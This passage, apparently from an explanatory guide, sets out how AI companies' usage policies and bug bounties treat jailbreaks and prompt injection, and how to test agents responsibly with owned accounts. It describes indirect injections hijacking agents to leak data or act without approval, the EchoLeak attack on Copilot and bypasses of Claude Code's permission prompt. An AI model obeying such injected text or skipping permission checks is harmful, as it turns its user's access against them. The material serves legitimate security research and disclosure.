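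Anthropic asked people who were unsure whether their research fitted the guidelines to write to it "before proceeding". Clear written approval would presumably count as the prior authorisation that the usage policy requires.

Anthropic kept the phrase about red-teaming in the HackerOne version of its policy until 7 May 2026. That day it published new bounty rules and, about 15 minutes later, closed the disclosure programme to new reports. The timing suggests that the new wording came from merging the two programmes, so the removal of the phrase is weak evidence that Anthropic deliberately changed its position on red-teaming.

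In the new rules, Anthropic describes the bounty as focused on its "infrastructure and code". It puts "issues related to model content and responses" out of scope, and gives jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations as examples. It still invites people to email it about jailbreaks they encounter. These rules were current in June 2026, so anyone planning a test may want to check for a later version.

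The main difference is that Anthropic now excludes a kind of result instead of a kind of activity. Suppose someone red-teaming Claude discovers a software error that lets one user read another's files. The old phrase gave Anthropic grounds to reject the report because the tester found the error by red-teaming. Under the new rules, the error is a flaw in code, and the method of discovery doesn't count against it unless it broke one of the research guidelines. The change doesn't help someone who finds only a jailbreak, because the new rules exclude jailbreaks by name and the usage policy still prohibits them without authorisation.

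### What the silence on prompt injection means

Neither the 2025 list nor the 2026 rules mention prompt injection. Anthropic accepts some reports of it, depending on what the injection does, but the omission doesn't mean that Anthropic permits testing for it.

If a customer's instruction makes a shop's Claude-based chatbot talk like a pirate, only the response has changed. That is an issue of model content and responses, which the 2026 rules exclude whether or not they name the technique. Anthropic may also have thought the word "jailbreaks" covered such cases. Its older developer documentation described jailbreaking and prompt injection together, as things users do to "generate inappropriate content".

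An indirect injection can affect more than the model's response. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks its user for permission before it runs certain commands. If an instruction hidden in a file caused it to run one without asking, the problem would lie partly in the software that handles permissions. In May 2026 Anthropic still welcomed reports of ways around this permission step, although it warned that many would be duplicates because it was already working on a broader fix. An injection that bypasses the step therefore looks eligible, even though the rules never use the term "indirect injection".

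Claude Code has a mode in which it edits files without asking each time, and other software on the computer may then run the edited files. Anthropic considers this the responsibility of the user who turned the mode on and does not count it as a vulnerability, so a tester who demonstrated an injection that way would probably have nothing to report.

The silence can't be read as permission, because the usage policy includes prompt injection in its ban on bypassing guardrails. That ban seems aimed at direct injection, since it refers to users who instruct the model to produce harmful outputs. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic warns people who connect Claude to machinery about "prompt injection or manipulation", where the user is the one at risk. A tester who hides an instruction in their own file for their own assistant to read is both attacker and user, and Anthropic does not address this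 case directly.

The usage policy requires authorisation, and the bounty is the natural source of it for any flaw the bounty covers. But whether the bounty covers an injection depends on the result, which the tester learns only by trying it. The test was probably authorised if it exposes a flaw in the permission step, but it may not have been if it produces only an odd sentence. A tester can reduce the risk of testing without authorisation by designing each test around a specific failure in the software, or by asking Anthropic first.

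### Bans and permissions at other companies

Perplexity, a smaller company that runs an AI search engine, forbids users to "attempt to circumvent, disable, or otherwise interfere with safety-related features", according to the extract that ConductAtlas quotes. These include features that restrict the generation of certain types of content. The clause is stricter than OpenAI's and Anthropic's in that it also covers failed jailbreaks, but narrower in that it protects only features related to safety. Getting a chatbot to talk like a pirate, for example, would interfere with a developer's instruction about style but probably wouldn't affect safety. Anthropic's clause is more likely to apply in that case, because it covers "restrictions" of any kind.

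Anthropic is the only one of the three companies that names prompt injection in its ban, and none of the three clauses makes an exception for tests that stay within the tester's own session. OpenAI's 2024 promise of safe harbor comes closest to express permission, and it required testers to interact only with their own accounts. But it referred to "model issues", with jailbreaks as an example, and did not mention prompt injection. A bounty that accepts prompt injection implicitly permits testing for it, at least when the tests follow the bounty's rules.

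Payment can also come from a company that cannot give permission. 0DIN runs a bounty for flaws in other companies' models. It advertises $500 to $1,000 for a "guardrail jailbreak" and $100 for extracting a system prompt, with some exclusions for particular models. Nine Anthropic models are listed as in scope, but Anthropic's usage policy requires authorisation from Anthropic, which 0DIN cannot give. 0DIN could therefore pay a tester for a jailbreak, and Anthropic could close the tester's Claude account over the same prompt.

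### One rude word, typed into one's own account

Suppose someone with a paid personal account coaxes an assistant into using a rude word. They use no automation and nobody else's data, and they show the result to no one.

| Company | Forbidden? | Paid? | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, without prior authorisation, if politeness counts as a guardrail | No | What a guardrail is; whether inviting jailbreak reports authorises any testing |
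| OpenAI | Yes, if politeness counts as a safeguard | No | What "unsolicited" means; whether the 2024 safe harbor for research on models still applies |
| Google | Depends on the purpose | No | Whether the research exception covers testing as well as reporting |
| Perplexity | Probably not, unless politeness counts as a safety-related feature | The quoted clause does not address payment | Which features relate to safety |

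The answers about payment are much firmer than those about permission, which mostly depend on undefined words that the company interprets first. Anthropic now reserves the right to act when it suspects a violation, whereas in 2024 it referred to violations it had learned of. It has also added a warning to the possible penalties, which would fit one rude word better than closing an account. A subscriber who asks for the word and is refused has little to worry about, since Anthropic notes that hitting a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

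Paying for the account doesn't change any of this. Admission to Anthropic's private jailbreak programme, which accepts applications on a rolling basis, could. Anthropic requires those it admits to sign a non-disclosure agreement and create a separate account using a HackerOne email alias. Permission to test from that account would not obviously extend to the subscriber's personal one. The rude word would earn nothing there either, because Anthropic is looking for universal jailbreaks.

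## Showing harm to another user with accounts the tester owns

Getting an assistant to say a rude word earns no reward because it affects only the person who asked for it. Manipulating an assistant becomes a security matter when the instruction comes from someone other than the person the assistant is working for.

An agent acts with its user's permissions, so it can open the user's email, while someone who only sends the user a message cannot. But a language model receives the user's request and the sender's message as text in one input, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which parts to obey. If it obeys the message, the sender gains use of the user's permissions. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy.

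In the example of the calendar invitation and the lamp, the prank works only if the prankster can put text in front of the assistant, the assistant treats that text as an instruction, and the assistant can do something the prankster couldn't do alone. If the owner's calendar rejects invitations from strangers, the text never arrives. If the assistant can read the calendar but can't control the lamp, the owner gets an odd sentence at worst. Companies set their rewards mainly by what the assistant does after it obeys, though testers may be tempted to concentrate on getting it to obey.

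### Google's rewards for actions and leaks

Google's highest category is "rogue actions", in which an attack makes an AI product change a victim's account or data. SecurityWeek reports that Google's October 2025 programme pays up to $20,000 for such an attack on a flagship product and up to $15,000 for one on a standard product. An attack that leaks sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in both tiers, and up to $10,000 in a third tier that Google calls "other".

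Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* reports a much lower maximum of $5,000 for model theft and for "phishing enablement", which means getting a product to help trick its user into, for example, typing a password into a fake page. The lower amount makes sense for phishing because the user still has to fall for the trick, whereas in a rogue action the assistant does the damage itself.

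Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that Google's base reward for the most serious flaw is $20,000. The same multipliers Google uses in its other programmes can raise the total to $30,000, the figure in many headlines. Expert Insights describes these multipliers as bonuses for exceptional reports.

The technology blog NoypiGeeks lists two of Google's examples under rogue actions. In one, an injection causes a Google Home device to unlock the user's front door. In the other, an assistant summarises someone's emails and sends the summary to an account that shouldn't have it. The second could just as well be a leak of sensitive data, which would lower the maximum reward for a flagship product by $5,000. A tester probably doesn't need to choose the right label, because a single Google panel reviews all the rewards, and SecurityWeek quotes Google's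 promise to issue "the highest reward possible across the abuse and security tables".

Harm is harder to show with the lamp than with the front door. Switching on the lamp changes something in the victim's home without approval, but the harm seems slight. A tester who can make an assistant operate a lamp would do well to check whether the same attack works on a lock they own.

### Microsoft's severity levels

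Microsoft rates a flaw's severity and then looks up the reward. Its severity guide for AI systems had three main categories when Microsoft introduced it in August 2023. One, model manipulation, covered tampering with a model during training. In September 2025 Microsoft removed this category from its Copilot rewards to match the revised guide.

Microsoft has also renamed the guide *Microsoft Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems* and added a part on harmful content, which it treats as in or out of scope without rating its severity. The Copilot bounty uses the old name when it explains which severities qualify and the new name in its list of exclusions. Both presumably refer to the current guide.

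Prompt injection belongs to the category "inference manipulation". Inference is the running of a trained model to get an answer, so the category covers attacks that change individual answers and leave the model itself alone. Microsoft rates an injection by its effect and by how much the victim has to do:

| What the attacker can do | What the victim has to do | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf | Nothing | Critical |
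| The same | One or more clicks, or some other interaction | Important |

In a copy of the guide from June 2026, Microsoft also lists attacks that only influence the model's output, but gives no severity for them. It uses the same scheme for altered inputs, such as an image with small changes that make a model misidentify it. Microsoft rates a related category, extracting what other users have typed, as Important if the text is confidential and Low if it is general or public.

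Microsoft's current rule is clearer than the 2023 version, which depended on whether the injected text "substantially" changed the model's behaviour. Microsoft now asks for a "specific security impact", such as files leaving somebody's account, and readers are less likely to disagree about whether that happened. Some room for judgement remains, because Microsoft also considers how easy the flaw is to exploit and describes its ratings as guidelines.

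For inference manipulation in Copilot, Microsoft pays $2,000 to $8,000 for a Critical flaw and $1,250 to $4,000 for an Important one, depending on the quality of the report. A good report of an Important flaw can earn twice as much as a poor report of a Critical one. Microsoft also pays $250 to $1,000 for Moderate flaws, but the guide doesn't use that rating for prompt injection.

Microsoft pays up to $30,000 for a Critical code injection, in which an attacker gets a system to run their program. The same severity can therefore be worth nearly four times as much under another heading. For an injection that leaks data, the more likely alternative is information disclosure, which pays up to $12,000. If a report qualifies under several headings, Microsoft pays the highest single award. It isn't clear from the table when a leak caused by prompt injection qualifies as information disclosure, but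 a tester has good reason to describe the leak fully and let Microsoft decide.

### What OpenAI counts as a hijack

OpenAI's safety bounty covers attacker text that can "reliably hijack a victim's agent". The hijacked agent must perform a harmful action or leak the user's sensitive information, and the behaviour must be reproducible at least half the time. An agent that reads a hidden instruction and only mentions it to the user doesn't qualify.

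OpenAI's announcement gives no numerical threshold for other reports to the programme. One category covers potentially harmful agent actions that OpenAI hasn't listed elsewhere, and reports in it must show "plausible and material harm". ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program* adds that any issue must be consistently reproducible, come from the design or implementation of an active product, and have clear steps that would address it. OpenAI says it can't reward "requests for general product improvements". A report that an agent is too trusting of web pages would probably count as such a request, so a tester needs to identify something more specific, such as an action the agent should have confirmed with the user but didn't.

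The programme includes OpenAI's browser Atlas, its coding agent Codex and the connectors that link ChatGPT to other services, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI pays up to $7,500 for a high-severity problem that can be reproduced consistently. A few days after the launch, the news site DIGIT found that OpenAI had paid for two reports, an average of $500 each.

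OpenAI's security bounty pays far more than its safety bounty. If an injection lets an attacker reach data or functions beyond their permissions, OpenAI wants the report sent to the security programme. The boundary is unclear, because nearly every successful hijack gives the attacker some use of the victim's permissions. It may be that flaws in the software's access controls belong in the security programme, while cases where an agent misuses its legitimate access belong in the safety programme. The choice could greatly affect the tester's reward, especially as Pogorelec notes that OpenAI multiplies the base reward for high-quality security reports and gives regular contributors larger bonuses.

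### Six in ten and sixty in a hundred

OpenAI's announcement gives the 50% threshold but not the number of attempts over which to measure it. Suppose a tester has an invitation that makes an agent send its owner's shopping list to the attacker, and it works 6 times in 10. Another tester gets the same result 60 times in 100. Both observed a rate of 60%, but the second has a much more precise estimate of the true rate, which is the rate they would see if they kept testing indefinitely.

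A confidence interval expresses this difference. A 95% interval comes from a method that, over many repeated experiments, gives a range containing the true rate about 95% of the time. One common version for success rates is the Wilson interval:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. It gives these results:

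| Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50.2% to 69.1% |

If the hijack succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts, the tester can say that it is real and that it worked in more than half of those attempts, but can't say with much confidence that its true success rate is above 50%. A hijack with a true success rate of only 40% would still succeed at least 6 times in about one out of six series of 10 attempts.

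With 60 successes in 100, the true rate is probably at least about half. A more cautious method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives 49.7% to 69.7%, which just includes rates below the threshold. The difference between lower bounds of 49.7% and 50.2% matters little, so it is sensible to report just the counts.

A more reliable hijack takes far fewer attempts to demonstrate. Nine successes in ten trials put the whole interval above 50%, so a tester with that result has little reason to run ninety more, especially when companies limit the traffic testers may generate.

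OpenAI may well accept 6 successes in 10 attempts as meeting its threshold of at least 50%, since the announcement doesn't require a confidence interval. But the staff who triage the report will probably try the attack themselves. If the true rate is 60%, there is about a one-in-six chance that fewer than five of ten attempts will succeed, and about a 32% chance that fewer than three of five will. A tester who has recorded 100 attempts can make a stronger case than one who has recorded ten that a poor result from a few attempts is consistent with the reported rate.

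The calculation assumes that the tester counts every attempt and decides in advance how many to make. Someone who stops when the score looks good can make a weak hijack seem strong. Suppose the true success rate is 30%, and the tester keeps going, with no limit on attempts, until at least half have succeeded. The chance of eventually reaching that point is 60%. In half of those cases, the first attempt works, which gives a perfect but meaningless record of one out of one.

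Each attempt should also use the same setup and start in a new conversation, because within one conversation the assistant may repeat what it did earlier or become more cautious after detecting something odd. The tester should decide beforehand what counts as a success. In this example, a natural choice is that the list arrives in the attacker's inbox, so an attempt fails if the agent drafts the email but asks its user before sending it.

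### One owner, two accounts

OpenAI requires testers who demonstrate harm to another user to use only test accounts they own as victims, and forbids them from putting any real-world account at risk, ITPro reports. A friend's account therefore doesn't qualify, even if the friend agrees. OpenAI's 2024 security bounty had a similar rule.

A tester can demonstrate an attack on another user with two accounts they own, because the protection that matters is between accounts. The company's systems should keep the two accounts as separate as if they belonged to different people. If text from the first account causes the second account's assistant to hand over a file, it could presumably do the same to a stranger's assistant.

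A two-account test works only if the attacking account has no more access than a real attacker would. If the accounts already share a folder and the injected instruction is in a document there, the test shows what a trusted colleague could do. That may still be a flaw, but it is less serious than one that anyone with an email address could exploit. A tester can avoid this problem by creating the accounts separately and connecting them only through the route under test, such as a single invitation.

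The victim's account also needs data for the attack to steal. A tester can fill it with invented material, such as a file containing a made-up phrase that appears nowhere else. If the phrase turns up in the attacker's inbox, it must have come from that file. Google and OpenAI both refer to "sensitive" data, so a fake payslip shows the consequences more clearly than a shopping list would, though either would demonstrate the leak.

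The tester should then use the victim's account as an ordinary user would, for example by asking the assistant what is on tomorrow's calendar. A hijack is weak evidence of risk to real users if it works only when the victim tells the assistant to open an unfamiliar invitation, follow every instruction inside and skip all confirmations. Microsoft excludes flaws that need "extensive or unlikely user actions" from its Copilot rewards, and some that result from how users have configured the product.

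One account is enough if an attacker could deliver the instruction through a public web page. The tester can put a harmless instruction on a website they own, which takes the place of the attacker's account, and ask their own assistant to read the page. If the tester instead types the instruction into a private note that nobody else can edit, the test shows that the assistant follows instructions in notes but not how an attacker would get one there, so the report is incomplete.

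A tester who owns both accounts may still have to follow another company's rules, because the message may pass through that company's service. This is common with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect assistants to outside tools and data. OpenAI requires testing of MCP risks to comply with the terms of any third parties involved. Someone who connects ChatGPT to another company's calendar service must therefore follow that company's terms too, even if the calendar is their own.

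### How testers identify themselves

To the company, a careful test can look like an attack, because in both, one account sends another a message with a hidden instruction and data moves between them shortly afterwards. Microsoft and Anthropic both ask testers to label their activity so that staff can tell tests from attacks.

Microsoft asks testers to include the string "MSOBB" in the name of their account or tenant "where possible". A tenant is an organisation's separate area within Microsoft's cloud services, with its own users and files. For the consumer version of Copilot, Microsoft requires a personal account and wants the report to include the conversation's ID. Testers can get the ID by typing a short command into the chat. Staff can use it to find the exact conversation, which helps when the same prompt might produce a different answer next time.

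The rules differ for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version that works inside Word, Outlook and other office software. Its bounty ran from 17 February to 18 March 2026 and was open only to participants in a live hacking event. Microsoft paid only for flaws rated Critical or Important. It required a work or school account, and its instructions tell testers to register for one, but they introduce the steps as creating a "test personal account".

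A tester who followed them with an employer's account could have given the assistant access to colleagues' files. A separate tenant with invented employees would avoid that and let the tester own both the attacker's and the victim's accounts. The tenant's name would include "MSOBB".

Anthropic is stricter. Under its May 2026 rules, testers "must" use their HackerOne email alias, which forwards messages to their real address, when creating any accounts. They also have to add a header, a line of information sent along with a request, that contains their HackerOne username.

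Under these rules, an account must use the alias as well as belong to the tester. Somebody who finds a flaw using the Claude account they have used for years has broken the alias requirement, even if no one else's data was involved. In a test with two accounts, both need the alias, since the rule applies to any account the tester creates. The header is also awkward for people who test in an ordinary browser window, because browsers don't add it unless the user installs something that does.

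Neither kind of label gives permission by itself. An account called "MSOBB" is still subject to Microsoft's rules, and a header won't make a jailbreak eligible for Anthropic's public bounty. But either label helps the company connect suspicious activity with a later report.

### EchoLeak

The best-known case of this kind is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, disclosed it in June 2025 after Microsoft had fixed it.

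The attack began with an email from an outsider to an employee of a company that used Copilot. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. When they later asked Copilot a question about their work, Copilot could retrieve the email as background material, along with internal documents. Instructions in the email could then cause Copilot to pass information from those documents to the outsider. Aim Labs had to get past several of Microsoft's protections, including one meant to detect injected instructions.

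Microsoft catalogued the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 and rated it Critical, at 9.3 out of 10. It fixed the problem on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said that no customers had been affected. The public evidence therefore concerns only what an attacker could have taken.

The case helps interpret Microsoft's current severity levels. The employee asked Copilot a question, yet Aim Labs called EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack and Microsoft scored it as needing no user interaction. This suggests that ordinary use of the assistant doesn't count as interaction. If so, an invitation that takes effect when its recipient asks about tomorrow's meetings could also be Critical if it leaked data or performed a privileged action. If the recipient had to click a link first, it would be Important.

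A Critical rating doesn't guarantee a large payment. The 2026 event's rules listed a reward of up to $8,000 for a flaw like EchoLeak, whether Microsoft classed it as inference manipulation or as information disclosure. Microsoft reserves the right to pay more, and might well do so for a flaw that exposes confidential documents at many companies.

### When a coding agent harms its own user

The victim is harder to identify when testing a coding agent such as Claude Code, because the agent usually runs on the user's own computer, with access to the user's own files, and a test may involve only one account. But the user can still be the victim of someone else's attack. For example, a developer might download a stranger's project and ask the agent to explain it, without knowing that the stranger has hidden an instruction in one of the files to run a command that harms the developer's computer.

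The main protection against this is Claude Code's permission prompt. Anthropic's bounty accepts reports of ways to bypass it, so a missing prompt counts as a flaw in itself. A tester can demonstrate a bypass on their own computer, using a project they wrote and a command that only creates an empty file. They don't need a second account or proof that anyone lost data.

This test is easier to apply than one based on harm, because it only requires checking whether Claude Code asked before running the command. It also doesn't matter much whether a stranger was involved, since the permission step fails in the same way if the agent misunderstands an innocent request and runs a command without asking. Microsoft's severity levels have no obvious place for that accident, because it involves no attacker and no other user. OpenAI's category for unlisted harmful actions doesn't mention an attacker, so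 it might cover the accident if the harm was material.

If Claude Code asks for permission and the user approves, the permission step has worked because the user got to decide, even if text in the project misled them about what the command would do. A tester could still argue that the permission request itself was misleading, for example because it didn't show the whole command. Anthropic doesn't say how it would treat a report of such a flaw in the software.

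More debatably, Anthropic holds users responsible for the results when they let Claude Code edit files without asking. This is reasonable for users who understand what they have agreed to, but many would think permission to edit files is weaker than permission to run commands. If another program automatically runs an edited file, permission to edit can amount to permission to run commands. A tester who thinks users are likely to misunderstand this could suggest a clearer warning. Anthropic offers $100, at its discretion, for reports that lead it to document a security risk.

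A genuine way around the permission step may still earn nothing, partly because Anthropic was preparing a broader fix in May 2026. Anthropic also pays only one bounty for flaws with the same underlying cause, and it goes to the first person whose report Anthropic can fully reproduce. Testers who find different ways around the step could therefore be competing for a single bounty.

Microsoft's Copilot bounty goes further and typically gives no award for a flaw if the company is already investigating broad mitigations for the pattern it belongs to. Both companies have a reason not to pay for each example separately, since one repair should remove them all. But this is hard on testers, who usually can't see what the company is already working on. Anthropic at least announced its project in the rules, so testers could decide whether to look for another way around the permission step or work on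 something else.

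## Other people's data: when a tester must stop

A tester who uses only their own accounts can still come across a stranger's data. A flaw may expose more than they expected, or an assistant may answer an ordinary question with what looks like somebody's medical record. Several clauses in Anthropic's May 2026 bounty rules cover this, and they are almost unchanged from its 2025 disclosure policy.

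### How far a proof may go

Anthropic asks testers not to exploit a flaw "beyond what is minimally required to reasonably prove" that it exists. Suppose a tester asks an assistant to list their files, and the list includes several names they don't recognise. The list already suggests that the assistant can access another account's files. Opening one would make the report more persuasive, but it would mean reading a stranger's file to prove what the list had largely shown. Anthropic also asks testers to avoid accessing, acquiring or using data that a flaw exposes.

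Microsoft sets a similar limit in its rules of engagement for security testing of its online services, including AI. It prohibits any use of a flaw "beyond initial proof of concept", such as looking through internal files, running further code or moving on to another system. Testers also may not use other people's passwords, even ones that have leaked publicly.

Microsoft is more permissive about how testers look for a flaw. It encourages them to try to bypass the restrictions in a system prompt, as long as they work within their own tenant or have explicit authorisation. It also encourages attempts to break out of certain shared containers, the isolated spaces where its cloud runs customers' code, but wants testers to stop as soon as they succeed.

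Read literally, limits like these could forbid repeating a hijack to measure how reliably it works, since one success arguably proves the flaw. Microsoft would probably treat a series of attempts between two test accounts as a single proof of concept, because it exposes nobody else's data. Lakera, which makes security software for AI applications, is stricter and tells testers to stop once they have established that a flaw exists. A tester could argue that one success doesn't establish much, but it would be safer to ask Lakera before repeating the attack.

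The companies also differ on whose accounts a tester may involve. Anthropic forbids attacks that would compromise the security or confidentiality of any account other than the tester's own. OpenAI is stricter and requires testers to use only accounts they own. Sending a friend a harmless calendar invitation as part of a test would break OpenAI's rule but probably not Anthropic's.

Microsoft's rules of engagement allow testing on systems that the tester has explicit permission to access. A test on a consenting friend's account might therefore comply with those rules but still fall outside Microsoft's cloud bounty, which restricts testing to accounts and tenants that the participant owns.

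### When to stop, and what to do with the data

| Company | When testing must stop | What to do about the data |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | No express rule | Don't keep it; mention the access in the report |
| Microsoft | On accidental access to data the tester has no right to | Notify Microsoft, delete the data, acknowledge the access in the report, don't share it |
| OpenAI, 2024 | When a flaw exposes other people's data or OpenAI's confidential data | Report immediately and delete all copies |
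| Lakera | On establishing a flaw, or on meeting any sensitive data | Notify Lakera immediately; disclose the data to nobody else |

Anthropic has no express stopping rule, but this matters less than the table suggests, because Anthropic tolerates access to other people's communications and data only if it is "inadvertent". The first time an assistant prints a stranger's record, the tester can fairly call it an accident. If they enter the same prompt again to see whether another record appears, they know what may happen, and it is hard to call the result inadvertent. Under Anthropic's rules they can still carry on with unrelated tests, whereas Microsoft and OpenAI tell testers to stop without saying whether that means the one test or all of them.

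Lakera's definition of sensitive data includes personal details, financial information and any party's trade secrets, so a tester who came across a stranger's sales forecast would have to stop. On its general bounty page, Microsoft tells testers to stop and get in touch if they are unsure whether an action is safe.

Testers can find it hard to avoid keeping other people's data, because evidence of a leak often contains the leaked data. In 2025 Anthropic asked testers to be ready to provide screenshots and screen recordings, and in the same policy told them not to "exfiltrate, download, or otherwise retain" data they collected. A screenshot of a leaked record provides that evidence but also retains the data. A careful tester could cover the contents before taking the screenshot, or skip the screenshot and describe the kind of information that appeared.

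The record will also be in the tester's chat history. If they delete the conversation immediately, the company may find it harder to trace what happened. Microsoft and OpenAI both list notification before deletion, which suggests that the tester should report the time and the conversation's identifier before deleting the text and any copies. Anthropic doesn't mention chat histories, so a tester might ask whether it wants the conversation left in place. Pasting the record into a rival's assistant to interpret it would share the data with another company.

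Anthropic and Microsoft both expressly require testers to include accidents in their reports, even embarrassing ones, and the company may need the information to meet its duties under privacy law.

### Invented, memorised or leaked

A stranger's record is good evidence of a leak when it comes from an ordinary database, but less so when it comes from a language model. The model may have generated a fictional record, since models readily produce plausible names, dates and diagnoses, or it may have memorised a real one from its training data. The service may also have leaked the record from another user's session, for example by attaching the wrong person's file to a request.

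Companies treat these cases very differently. Invented records usually earn no reward, because Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all exclude hallucinations. In 2024 OpenAI specifically excluded "getting the model to pretend to give you answers to secrets".

Vendors agree less about memorised records. In its 2023 criteria, Google accepted reports of training data extraction only if the attack reproduced sensitive, non-public information. Microsoft gives extracting training data as an example of prohibited access. OpenAI said in 2024 that it might reward academic research on the disclosure of training data "in some very limited cases", and asked for research papers instead of bounty reports. Anthropic doesn't mention memorised data, and could class it either as a problem with the model's responses, which it excludes, or as a breach of confidentiality.

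To show that a model has memorised private information, testers have to make it produce some, yet Google tells participants in its general bounty never to attempt to access anyone else's data. Google's criteria presumably allow a small demonstration, so a tester who obtained one private address would have a better claim to be within the rules than one who collected a thousand.

A leak from another session is a conventional security flaw, even if it was found in an unusual way, and it belongs in OpenAI's security bounty. The same few lines of text could therefore be a worthless finding, a critical one or something the tester was forbidden to seek, depending on where they came from, which the tester can't see.

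The text itself is little help in judging whether a response contains another person's data. If a software error discards a user's question and sends the model an empty input, the model can still pick a first word at random and continue from there, producing a fluent report on a company nobody asked about. The user sees what looks like an answer meant for someone else, even though no other user was involved.

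Some obvious ways to check whether the record is real would break the rules. Searching for the person named in it would mean using the data, and finding them wouldn't show whether the record came from a leak or from a web page the model had memorised. Repeating the prompt might help, because invented details tend to change from one answer to the next, but it could also expose more of a real person's record.

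A simple calculation shows why a convincing appearance proves so little:

odds of a leak after seeing the text = odds beforehand × P(text | leak) / P(text | invention)

The last part compares how likely the text would be if it had leaked with how likely it would be if the model had invented it. If one such record in a thousand is a real leak, and a real record is twice as likely as an invented one to look this convincing, the chance that this one is real rises only from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 500. The tester should still stop, because treating an invented record as real wastes some time, while treating a real one as invented could expose someone's medical history.

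### A marker in the tester's own second account

A tester can get much stronger evidence by putting a unique marker of their own choosing in a second account they own, then trying to make the assistant in their first account reveal it. Microsoft encourages people to create test accounts or trial tenants for this kind of cross-account testing.

The marker should be random. Four words drawn by dice from a list of 7,776 can form about 3.7 quadrillion sequences (7,776⁴). If the tester starts with the same odds of 1 in 1,000, and a leak would almost certainly contain the marker, seeing it raises the odds of a leak, rather than a lucky guess, to more than a trillion to one. A phrase the tester made up would be weaker evidence, since a model might generate it too. Random words also work better than a long string of letters and digits, which a model may copy incorrectly.

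Memorisation is equally implausible if the tester created the marker that morning, because the model finished its training earlier. The tester could still have made a mistake in the setup. The marker might have reached the first account through a shared folder, or the tester might have typed it there while making notes. It must also stay off the public web, where an assistant with a search tool could find it. If the tester puts different markers in a chat, an uploaded file and the calendar, they can also tell which part of the account leaked.

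Since the tester owns everything in both accounts, they can repeat the test, keep the screenshots and send the company the whole record. The clauses on other people's data no longer restrict the test, but the limits on traffic and further exploitation still apply.

Failing to find a marker proves much less than finding one. If a fault occasionally shows one user a chat belonging to another, chosen at random from a hundred million, the chance that it picks the tester's second account is one in a hundred million each time. Markers work for flaws that an attacker can aim at a particular account, but they are nearly useless for random leaks. They also can't help someone who wasn't running a test when the strange text appeared. Testers can't easily use them to study memorisation either, because testers don't control what goes into the training data.

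### The health-data report on Bugcrowd

A 2026 Bugcrowd report about ChatGPT shows how hard it can be to settle the question afterwards. In *URGENT*, the independent researcher Uzonyi (2026) alleges that ChatGPT disclosed another user's session and file data, including health information, during ordinary use. The full title attributes the leak to prompt injection, but Uzonyi says in the text that no injection was involved and calls the label an artefact of the reporting process.

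Uzonyi says reviewers closed the original report as "not reproducible" and asked for proof of impact, then marked a follow-up as a duplicate. After he filed a third report, the original was reopened, and he was told that a broader internal review had validated the technical issue, which "occurred only in narrow conditions". OpenAI rated the report P1 (critical), paid $2,000 and marked the issue resolved.

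OpenAI confirmed less than Uzonyi alleged. It acknowledged that he had seen unexpected output that "appeared to contain potentially sensitive information" unrelated to his conversation, and said it had addressed the underlying issue. In his abstract, Uzonyi describes the data as "later confirmed by the vendor to be authentic", but later in the same text he writes that OpenAI did not confirm that the content was authentic, belonged to another user, or included personal or health information. These statements contradict each other, and the second matches the message he attributes to OpenAI.

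We therefore know only that OpenAI found and fixed a technical fault and considered the report critical. That rating makes a real leak more plausible, since a company would have less reason to give top priority to a harmless hallucination. But a fault that made ChatGPT invent records would also fit OpenAI's wording.

Uzonyi suggests two ways a real leak could have happened. Services often save some of the computation from one request to speed up later ones, and a mix-up in this saved data could combine one user's text with another's request. Alternatively, ChatGPT might have searched uploaded files without properly limiting the search to the user's own. Uzonyi had no access to OpenAI's systems and did not run controlled tests to decide between these explanations, so both remain hypotheses.

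OpenAI also limited what Uzonyi could publish. According to a notice at the top of the text, OpenAI was still analysing the fix and had authorised him to state only that he "successfully submitted a bug bounty report and received an award". Under the same notice, nobody should post the draft publicly before OpenAI approves it in writing. Bugcrowd nevertheless displays it as a disclosed report, so OpenAI may have approved it later without Uzonyi updating the notice. He leaves out the prompts, the steps to reproduce the output and anything that could identify the patient.

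Uzonyi recommends that companies check such reports against their internal records before closing them. This is sensible, because only the company can look up whether a matching file exists, and failing to reproduce a rare fault doesn't show that nothing leaked. His criterion for when to check is more debatable. He argues that it would be unusual for a model to fabricate structured, consistent personal details, but he also says that fabricated content is often indistinguishable from real data. The second claim is closer to how models behave. Specific details are therefore weak evidence of a leak, though they may still justify a check because of the harm a missed leak could do.

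### Proving severity without looking further

The reviewers' request for proof of impact conflicts with the rules on other people's data. The most direct proof that a stranger's data has leaked is the data itself, which OpenAI's 2024 rules required testers to delete. If a tester stops at the first sign of a leak, reviewers may say the report doesn't show enough impact.

Google's general bounty rules address how testers can demonstrate severity "if I'm not supposed to snoop around". Google says they should report a potential flaw as soon as they discover it, and its panel will consider the maximum impact. It adds that it routinely pays more for useful reports when the tester missed or couldn't fully analyse the consequences.

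For certain flaws in an ordinary Google application, Google pays $31,337 if the flaw exposes especially sensitive personal information, $13,337 if it exposes other personal or confidential data, and $5,000 for anything else. Without Google's promise, a tester would have a strong incentive to open a few files to find out which category applied.

However, Google also says it bases its assessment of impact on what a report shows, "and not on a potential impact". The two rules are compatible if Google wants a realistic account of the attack but will work out for itself how much data the flaw exposes. A tester gives Google enough to do that by showing that one test account can read another's files, but not by speculating about what an unfamiliar password-like string might open. A tester who stops early still needs to write a clear report, because Google can halve the reward for a poor one.

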